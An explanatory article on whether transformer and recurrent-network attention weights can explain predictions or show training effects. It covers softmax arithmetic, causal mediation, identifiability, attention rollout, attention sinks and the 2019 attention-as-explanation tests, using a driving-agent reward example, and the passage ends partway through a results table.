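# Attention weights as explanation and as evidence of training effects in neural models

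## What attention weights are and three claims made from them

Attention weights are numbers that a neural network computes to set how much each part of an input feeds into the next step of the calculation. A part may be a word in a sentence, a patch of an image or, in a self-driving system, a nearby car. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights used to update one position sum to 1, so they are easy to show as a heat map. Researchers first added attention to older kinds of network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) then built the transformer around it in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most large language models now follow that design.

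People interpret attention weights in two ways. Some use them to explain a single output, for example by saying that a model classified a film review as negative because of the word with the high weight. Others compare networks with different training and treat differences in attention as evidence of what the training did. Both are causal claims, and a heat map alone cannot show whether either is true.

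### How a head computes its weights

A transformer turns its input into a row of positions, each holding a vector (a list of numbers). In text, each position corresponds to a token, which is a word or piece of a word. An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of learned numbers to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the position holds, and the value is that information in the form the head passes on.

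To find the weights for one position, the head takes that position's query and computes its dot product with every key: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. It divides each result by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the length of a key, and this gives the score. A function called softmax then turns scores into weights, by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Last, the head multiplies every value by its weight and adds them up. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole procedure, for all positions at once, as

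$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values.

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers of *e* are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each power by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head would output 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or 14.2. In the original transformer each value is a vector of 64 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

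Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the largest weight from 0.67 to 0.87. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the gradients, the signals that steer training, become extremely small. They divided the scores by the square root to counteract this.

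Softmax also makes the weights sum to 1, so one weight can rise only if others fall. If only the first score in the example rises, from 2 to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The middle position loses more than half its weight although its own score has not changed. A fall in attention to one position can therefore result entirely from a higher score at another.

### Heads, layers and the running sum

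Each layer of the original transformer has eight attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence, has six layers. One sentence therefore produces 48 attention patterns in the encoder alone, where an attention pattern is all the attention weights of one head on one input. Later models have far more layers; GPT-3 has 96. So "the model's attention" does not refer to a single object, and a single heat map shows either one selected head or an average over many.

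Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original vector for the position plus everything the earlier layers have added. The heads of a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own result. A feed-forward layer between attention layers processes each position separately and adds its result too. Information can therefore bypass any one head, because the vector still carries what the other parts have added even if that head contributes nothing.

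Elhage and colleagues also stress that a head does two separable jobs. Queries and keys determine which positions the head draws from, and an attention pattern records only this choice. The value matrix, together with an output matrix that maps the result back into the running sum, determines what the head takes from those positions and what it adds to the sum.

### What training changes

"Weights" can also mean the learned numbers in the network's matrices, which are better called parameters. Parameters are fixed once training ends, while a head computes new attention weights for every input.

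Training starts with random parameters, determined by a number called the seed, and adjusts them in small steps to improve some measure of success. In pretraining, the network learns from a large, general dataset; a language model learns to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and a formula or a judge returns a number called the reward, which training uses instead of example answers to make the actions that led to high reward more likely.

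Usually, none of these methods scores the attention weights directly. Attention changes because training alters the matrices that produce queries and keys, or the earlier layers that feed into them. The same training steps also alter the value matrices and the feed-forward layers, so a reward can affect behaviour in many ways besides changing the attention weights.

Rewards for driving agents often consist of penalties. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) penalised their agents for hitting a vehicle or the road border, crossing a red light and accelerating harshly. The collision penalty grew with speed and was three times as large at 20 metres per second as at a standstill. A reward that counts only crashes gives a near miss the same score as a drive with wide margins, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.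 One remedy is to penalise a short time-to-collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed its motion.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose engineers train two driving agents in the same way, except that the reward for one, the penalised agent, includes a penalty for near-collisions. The other is the plain agent. This example is loosely based on a comparison in *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026). The penalised agent puts more attention weight on other cars and keeps a longer gap to the car ahead. One engineer says that it watches other cars more because the reward penalised near-collisions, and that this is why it drives more carefully. This statement contains three claims.

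The *explanation claim* is that the inputs with high attention weights are responsible for a particular output, for example that the agent braked at this moment because of the car with the high attention weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that much work on language assumes, usually without stating it, that the words with high weights are responsible for the prediction. They disputed this assumption. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate that followed, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues note that the dispute is mostly about explanations of particular decisions, though some researchers also use attention to describe a model as a whole.

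The *training claim* is that training caused a change in attention, in this case that the penalty caused the heavier weights on cars. This claim doesn't establish what effect those weights have. Benabdelouahad and colleagues make the training claim about their agents but explicitly decline to say that attention explains the agents' decisions.

The *mediation claim* combines the other two. It is the claim that training changed behaviour by changing attention, for example that the penalty lengthened the gap through the heavier weights on cars. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard statistical illustration of mediation, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on an illness but also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also acts on the illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect and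 an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

Vig and colleagues treated attention heads and single neurons as mediators, components through which a change of wording might affect a language model's output. Given "The nurse said that", a model rated *he* 0.14 times as likely as *she* to come next. When they replaced *nurse* with *man*, the ratio rose to 13.1. This shift is the total effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held a component at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original word but gave the component the value it would have had after the change.

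In the driving case, the reward replaces the wording. The total effect is the difference in gap between the two agents. To estimate the indirect effect, an experimenter could give the plain agent the penalised agent's attention weights, change nothing else, and measure how much of the increase in gap appears. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total in a non-linear network, and Vig and colleagues were surprised that theirs roughly did. The driving experiment is also harder because the two agents are separate networks whose parts may not correspond.

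### What counts as causal evidence

To support arrows like these, someone must change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and find that a difference follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the philosophical version of this idea, which requires a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Two of its examples apply well here.

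A falling barometer accompanies storms because low air pressure causes both, so turning the dial by hand doesn't bring a storm. Similarly, a car that cuts in may both raise an attention head's weights on cars and make the agent brake. The weights and the braking would then rise together on every drive, even if the agent brakes because of something other than that head's output. Logging more drives won't show whether the weights affect braking. Testing that requires changing the weights while keeping the scene the same.

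The other example is the placebo. A doctor gives patients an inert drug, and they recover because being treated cheers them up. Here someone did intervene, but the intervention affected the outcome indirectly. Similarly, if an experimenter sets all the weights on cars to zero, the driving may get worse because the later layers receive a vector unlike any in training, not because they lack information about cars. The same risk applies to any ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes.

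In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using the three rungs of Pearl's ladder: whether A and B go together, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one, and they think researchers often describe correlations as if they were the results of interventions. The explanation claim is about one output, so it belongs on the top rung, where they consider most claims hard to verify. Vig and colleagues are more optimistic because researchers can run the same network twice on the same sentence, whereas they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The two views are closer than they seem, since a rerun shows what one particular edit does to one particular output, but not what another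 edit would have done or whether the result holds for the next input.

Testing the training claim requires repeating the whole training run with the same network design, data and schedule, changing only the reward. Even then, one pair of agents is weak evidence, because two runs with the same reward but different seeds also produce different networks. A comparison needs several runs with each reward to separate the reward's effect from random variation.

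### How the claims come apart

With that standard in hand, it is easy to build cases in which one claim holds and another fails.

Suppose that zeroing the weight on the car ahead stops the penalised agent from braking, and that a check rules out the placebo problem. The explanation claim is then true of that output. Suppose the engineers then retrain both agents with ten new seeds, and the plain agents put the heavier weights on cars about as often as the penalised agents do. The original difference came from the seed, so the training claim is false, and so is the mediation claim, which depends on it.

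The reverse is also possible, with heat maps that look the same as in the previous case. Over ten seeds, the penalised agents reliably put more weight on cars, so the training claim is true. But the later layers do not use the information this head brings in, and the agent brakes on information that arrives through other heads. Restoring the old attention weights or setting them to zero does not change the driving, so the explanation and mediation claims are both false.

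A careful person is most likely to be misled when the explanation and training claims are both true but the mediation claim is false. Suppose the penalty raised the weight on the car ahead from 0.2 to 0.4. Setting the weight to zero makes the agent fail to brake, so the attention matters. But setting it back to 0.2 leaves the agent's long gap unchanged, because 0.2 already brought in all the information it needed. The gap grew because training changed the feed-forward layers, which now trigger braking at a greater distance. The mediation claim is false in this example because the part of attention that training changed, the increase from 0.2 to 0.4, is not the part that behaviour depends on.

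Mediation can also hold where an explanation fails. Restoring the plain agent's weights may bring back the short gap across a thousand drives, even if on one of those drives the agent puts a high weight on a van in the next lane when it is actually braking for a red light. The only impossible combination is mediation without the training claim, because attention can't mediate an effect of training if training didn't change attention.

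### Faithfulness and plausibility

The van would have fooled most viewers because a nearby van is a sensible reason to brake. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. An explanation can have either without the other, and they regard the plausible but unfaithful kind as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction.

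Asking people whether a heat map looks right therefore measures only plausibility, since people who need the explanation do not already know how the model works. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what it did. Jacovi and Goldberg also do not accept that being part of the computation makes attention faithful by design, and they say this claim needs to be tested too.

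Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful an explanation method is, for which models and on which inputs, than require it to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds the condition that the check must be able to refute the explanation. For the driving agent, that means predicting how the braking should change when someone alters the weight on the car, and then altering it.

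## What the mathematics says a weight can and cannot tell

Some limits on reading attention weights follow from the arithmetic of an attention head alone. They matter for treating weights as explanations, and even more for treating differences in weights between two models as evidence of training effects, because each model applies its weights to different value vectors.

### A weight is one factor of a contribution

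Because a head's output matrix acts linearly, applying it to each value before the weighted sum gives the same answer as applying it afterwards. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to write the output at position *i* as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where *α<sub>i,j</sub>* is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the vector that the value and output matrices together produce from position *j*. Each term of the sum is one position's contribution, and its length is the weight times the length of that vector.

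Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on vectors of length 0.1 and 5. The weighted vectors then have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the second position contributes more than five times as much as the first, even though it has a ninth of the weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this effect in BERT, a 2018 Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. The effect was strongest at the separator token, a meaningless marker that closes each paragraph. Heads often gave it very large weights, but the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so its contribution was small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to zero, at −0.06. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution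 of common words like "the" mainly through shorter vectors, which a heat map of weights does not show.

They also tested contributions against reference word alignments, using a German-to-English translation model. They guessed which German word matched each English word, first by the largest weight and then by the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% for contributions and 29.8% for weights. These are averages over five seeds, and the rate for weights varied by 3.7 points between seeds, so the gain is modest.

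The length of a contribution doesn't determine its effect on the output either. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a contribution can point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

The plain driving agent gives the car ahead a weight of 0.2, and the penalised agent gives it 0.4. If training also halved the length of the car's vector, the car contributes no more in the penalised agent than it does in the plain one. The car's contribution can also double while the heat maps stay identical, if its vector becomes twice as long. Anyone comparing the agents should log the vectors as well as the weights, which takes little extra work because the model already computes them.

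### Shares of a fixed total

A position's attention weight can fall because another position's score rose or because its own score fell, and the weights alone don't show which. For two positions with scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Both weights become 0.50 if the second score rises to 1 or if the first falls to 0.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the head's output is the same in both cases. The weights do determine the difference between two positions' scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their weights. Changing a third position's score doesn't affect that ratio.

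"The penalised agent attends more to cars" thus means that it attends more to cars relative to everything else in the scene. Training may have lowered the scores of lane markings without changing those of cars. An analyst can narrow this down by checking which log ratios of attention weights differ between the agents, such as cars to lane markings or cars to traffic lights.

The total attention on a group of positions also depends on how many positions it contains. If ten positions have equal scores and three of them are cars, the cars receive 0.30 of the attention. If three more cars arrive with the same score, the six cars receive 0.46, with no change in the model. Two agents that drive differently will end up in different traffic, so a fair comparison requires running both on the same recorded scenes.

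### Different weights, same output

A head's output may not be enough to identify the weights that produced it, because different weights can give the same output. For example, if a head's transformed vectors are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1 at three positions, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an output of 0.2, and so do weights of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15. The peak of the heat map moves from the first position to the second, but everything after the head receives the same number.

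In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for long inputs. Write *A* for the attention pattern and *T* for the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors, so that the head's output is *AT*. If some change *Ã* to the weights satisfies *ÃT* = 0, then

$$(A+\tilde A)\,T=A\,T$$

and the output stays the same. Such changes exist whenever the input has more positions than a value vector has numbers, which is 64 in BERT. More than 64 vectors in a space of 64 dimensions can't all be independent, so some combination of them adds up to zero.

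The new weights must also sum to 1, which uses up one more dimension, so the proof needs at least 66 tokens. The weights cannot be negative, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change is always possible. When almost all the weight is on one position, only very small changes are possible. Otherwise, longer inputs allow more freedom, and the weights of one position can vary in at least 63 independent directions for 128 tokens and at least 447 for 512.

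Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention is identical to the raw weights for passages shorter than 64 tokens and diverges from them as passages get longer. The raw weights' peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappears in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding from vector lengths.

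Effective attention can contain negative numbers, so its values are no longer shares of a total. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, changed the subtraction so that the result sums to 1 again. They applied it to pairs of weights that had given the same predictions in the 2019 substitution tests, and the two members of each pair came out the same to within numerical precision. Their proof that the result is never negative must contain an error, because for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on the values 1, 0 and −1, their method gives roughly 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

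*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), by Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, raises a better objection to the original argument, which is that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights but not how it makes them. The scores come from queries and keys of limited length, so a head can't produce every possible table of scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative patterns of weights for each. Every pattern required a table of scores that the head could not have produced. Weights are therefore better determined than the proof suggests, though a random search like this could miss alternatives that the head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still don't consider the weights unique.

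For one trained model and one input, the queries and keys determine the weights, so alternative weights that would give the same output are hypothetical. A second model has different queries and keys and might actually produce those alternative weights. The two attention patterns could then look very different without changing the head's output. This is easy to check for models with the same design by applying the second model's weights to the first model's vectors and seeing whether the head's output changes.

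### From positions back to words

Each vector entering the first layer represents one token, but later layers work on vectors that already contain information from other positions. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of its own token each vector in BERT still contained by measuring how strongly the vector responded to small changes in each input token. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, a different token contributed the most.

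Even so, a simple linear map could pick out the original token from among those in the same text for 93% of the vectors in the last layer. A vector remains identifiable as its word even though most of its content comes from elsewhere. If a head in layer 10 puts a high weight on "bank", it may be using information that reached that position from "river".

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one table *A<sub>ℓ</sub>*, mixes this half and half with the identity matrix *I* to represent the part of each vector that bypasses the heads, and multiplies the layers together:

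$$\hat A_\ell=0.5\,A_\ell+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\,\hat A_1$$

Suppose that in each of two layers, after the mixing step, the first position keeps 0.6 of its own content and takes 0.4 from the second, while the second keeps 0.7 and takes 0.3 from the first. Content from the second word can reach the first position by moving in the first layer and staying there in the second (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), or by staying in place in the first layer and moving in the second (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28). Rollout adds the two products and attributes 0.52 of the first position's content to the second word.

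This assumes that the bypass always carries exactly half, that all heads count equally, and that tokens combine in proportion to the weights. It ignores the length of the vectors and the effect of the feed-forward layers. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that these are simplifications.

They tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, against 0.29 for raw weights. In the first layer, raw weights did better, at 0.69 against 0.32. Rollout had only a small advantage in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where its correlation with a gradient-based measure was 0.13, against 0.09 for raw weights.

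Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each word. Bibal and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a result fairly among contributors, while raw weights are not. However, the result being divided is the flow through the attention graph, which is still a simplified picture of the model.

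Most chatbots use models in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. This gives early tokens more routes forward, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would bias both methods towards them. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, adapted rollout to such models and found large artefacts, though at the last two image patches rather than the first. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in image classifiers, rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest, so it can't show why the model chose one class over another.

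Depth brings another difficulty. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), Biccari, Huang and Zuazua trained transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements. To compare the rows of the rollout table, they used a coefficient that is 1 when two rows don't overlap and 0 when all rows are identical. It fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, at which point every position had practically the same rollout profile.

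Much of this convergence could come from the method itself. If every attention weight were equal, the half-and-half mixing would halve the coefficient at each layer, giving 0.125 after 3 layers and about 0.000001 after 20. That is close to what Biccari and colleagues measured, so the convergence is poor evidence of learning. The shape of the shared profile did differ, since it was nearly uniform in untrained models and seven to nine times as far from uniform in trained ones. But when Biccari and colleagues trained the same design with three seeds, the rankings of the measurements had correlations of only about 0.65 to 0.80 between seeds. A difference between two rewards would have to exceed this variation before it could be attributed to the reward. They add that establishing a causal link between training, profile and prediction would require interventions.

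### Attention sinks

Because the attention weights must sum to 1, a head can't give zero to every position. A head that links verbs to their subjects must still distribute all of its attention when the text contains no verb. In trained language models, the surplus tends to collect on a token that carries little information, usually the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the fixed total as a widely discussed explanation for these sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adds that the first token's value vector is close to zero, so the weight on it contributes almost nothing. The separator token in BERT seems to work in much the same way.

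Attention sinks depend little on the token's meaning, since they also appear in sequences of random tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) tracked the first token through the layers of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The attention weight on that token is low at first and jumps at around layer 2, where the length of its vector also rises sharply. The paper attributes the jump to the longer vector, but the fact that both rise together shows only a correlation.

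An intervention gives stronger evidence that the cause lies upstream. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) edited the vectors leaving a layer after that layer had computed its attention. The layer's own attention weights therefore did not change, but the sinks in later layers did. In the Qwen2.5 language model, the edit reduced the next layer's preference for the first position, although later layers could weaken the effect.

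Attention sinks may have no single cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the parts that produce the sink in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but each of those parts is missing from some other models that still have sinks.

The function of sinks is also unsettled. Some theorists think they prevent oversmoothing, in which the vectors at different positions become too similar. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) argues that this theory doesn't rule out other patterns, such as a diagonal one, where each position attends to itself. It treats both sinks and diagonal patterns as ways of switching a head off, and finds diagonal patterns common in pretrained transformers.

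Sinks complicate comparisons between models. Suppose one model's head puts 0.8 on the sink, 0.1 on a car and 0.1 on the road, and another's puts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The weight on the car has doubled, but it is still equal to the weight on the road. If the sink's vector is zero and the other vectors are the same in both models, training has doubled the length of the head's output without changing its direction. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights would give 0.5 and 0.5 in both models. This shows that the relative weights are unchanged but hides the change in output length, so an analyst needs both the original and the rescaled weights. The change may also come from outside the head's own matrices, since a change in the vectors it receives from earlier layers can be enough.

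### Comparison with post-hoc methods

Post-hoc methods score each part of an input after training without using the attention weights, and the result is known as a saliency map. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each token. LIME removes words at random many times and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting outputs. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for both kinds of explanation in a model small enough to analyse exactly. It is a text classifier with one layer of *K* heads, and its score is

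$$f(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)}\,\bigl(w^{(i)}\cdot v_t^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where *α* is the weight on token *t* in head *i*, *v* is the token's value vector and *w* is the head's part of the final linear layer. A positive score means a positive review.

The term in brackets can be negative, whereas an attention weight never is. Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only attention ranked "popular" first, whether the researchers took the mean or the maximum over heads. Only LIME and one of the gradient methods marked "questionable" as counting against a positive classification. Averaging over heads can also hide contributions that cancel out. If two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5, and the bracketed terms are +1 and −1, the average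 weight is 0.5 while the word's total contribution is zero.

Gradients also reflect how changing a word changes its key, and so how the head divides its attention among all the words. The formula for contributions leaves this out. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods capture more useful information than attention weights do. Their conclusion is convincing for their model, whose final score depends directly on the signs that attention weights lack. It doesn't show that every saliency map is faithful in a deep network, and they acknowledge that methods like LIME can go wrong by testing the model on inputs unlike any it saw in training. Because attention weights have no sign, a heavier weight on a car could push either of the two driving agents towards braking or away from it.

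Lopardo and colleagues also review theoretical work on small tasks that is relevant to interpreting differences between models. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn the rules of nested brackets and found that one layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while accuracy stays high. Cui and colleagues (2024) found two solutions to a simple counting task, one with an attention pattern that hardly depends on the tokens and one with a pattern that depends on them strongly. If two training runs ended in different solutions, the networks' heat maps would look very different even though both networks could count.

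## Tests of attention as explanation on a trained model

In 2019, three research groups used trained text models to test the claim that attention weights explain a model's predictions. Much of the later work reuses their tests or responds to them. Some tests compared attention weights with other measures of importance, while others changed the weights and recorded the effect on the prediction. The groups disagreed, partly because they expected different things of an explanation.

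Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary. The groups mainly used bidirectional versions, which read the text in both directions and produce one vector per word. In the simplest design, a single attention layer takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. This design produces one attention pattern per text, so researchers don't have to choose among attention heads.

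### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the prediction. Their tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, reading hospital discharge notes and answering questions about a text.

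They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. For film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, so they agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Leave-one-out scores agreed with attention about as poorly, with averages between 0.05 and 0.44 across the tasks.

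Part of this could be noise, because a long review has many words that don't matter, and their order in any ranking is more or less random. Jain and Wallace accepted this but gave two reasons to think noise wasn't the main cause. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than either did with attention, although the same irrelevant words were present. And when they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 for film reviews and 0.81 for discharge notes about anaemia.

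They didn't rule out that attention ranks the few most important words correctly and misorders only the rest. They also didn't assume that gradients show a word's true importance to the model. Low agreement between the two measures shows that at least one is a poor guide to importance, and finding out which requires an intervention.

### Substituting other weights

Jain and Wallace's second argument was that if different weights would have given the same prediction, a heat map of the actual weights can't show why the model made it. They held a trained model's word vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between weights with the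 Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

One example is a film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, with a heavy weight on "waste". A search for alternative weights found a set that emphasised "was" instead and still gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Every dataset had many texts for which very different weights left the prediction almost unchanged. The main exception was discharge notes of patients with diabetes, where moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

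The changes are small partly because they are measured in probability. When a classifier is nearly certain, its probability hardly moves even if the underlying score does. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 corresponds to a shift in that score from about −4.6 to −4.1, which could have mattered a good deal in a review near the borderline. The example with "waste" is therefore less dramatic than it looks, but near-certainty can't explain why the same shuffles had large effects on the diabetes notes.

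### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors among those entering the attention layer. This is an easier test than whether the weights identify the important words of the original text. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

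Removing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most exceptions the two effects were nearly equal. However, even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often about the same, and removing the top vector usually didn't change the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

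They therefore removed vectors in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after a few removals. For comparison, they also removed vectors in random order, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and in order of weight times gradient. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order but considerably more than either gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

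Many decisions flipped only after most of the text had been removed. This is a problem for reading a heat map as a short list of reasons. Softmax usually produces a few large weights and a long tail of tiny ones, and the words in the tail often contained enough information to preserve the decision. The model may still have used the top words, since redundant evidence can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. But redundancy affects every ranking, and ranking by gradients still identified smaller sets of words whose removal flipped the decision.

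### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but criticized their use of substituted attention weights. They argued that a trained component computes the real weights, whereas the substituted weights came from a search that ignored that component, so no actual model had produced them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output number fixed, and it started afresh for every review. Given the mathematics of weighted sums, it is not surprising that such a search finds alternative weights.

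Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that Jain and Wallace demanded too much. People offer attention as *an* explanation, and a second explanation doesn't make the first false. This reply works if an explanation only has to be plausible. They agreed that if it has to be faithful, a model that could give the same predictions with very different weights would be a problem. They proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent model on six of the classification tasks.

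Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test was to train models whose attention weights were always equal. On the two news tasks, these did almost as well as models with learned attention. On one task, they had an F1 score of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the positive cases and raises fewer false alarms.) Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both tasks. If a task doesn't need attention, finding that shuffling the weights has no effect is poor evidence about attention in general. The equal-weights test is less informative about a particular trained model, because a model trained with equal weights may have learned to solve the task in another way.

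Next they trained eight models that differed only in their seed, to see how much attention varies by chance. On SST, a set of short sentences from film reviews, the attention patterns were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, the patterns for patients without the diagnosis varied widely from the change of seed alone, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace found on that task less remarkable. These results suggest that testing whether training changed a model's attention requires measuring the variation between seeds separately for each task, and even for each class.

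The third test checked whether a trained recurrent model's attention weights were arbitrary by reusing them in a much simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help such a network. On the diabetes task, it reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The ordering was the same on the other three tasks, though the gaps were smaller.

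This is good evidence that trained attention tracks which words are informative for the task. It's weaker evidence about why the original model gave a particular output, because a word can be informative without the model relying on it. The transferred attention weights also came from a network that had processed the whole text, so they may have carried some of that context into the simple network.

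### Training a model to attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test removed the weakness they had found in the substitutions. They trained an entire second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention away from the first model's. The training minimised

$$\text{distance between predictions}-\lambda\times\text{distance between attention patterns}$$

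where a larger *λ* puts more pressure on the attention to differ. Now the alternative weights came from a working attention component, and one set of parameters had to serve for every text.

| Task | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Divergence of adversary's attention (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
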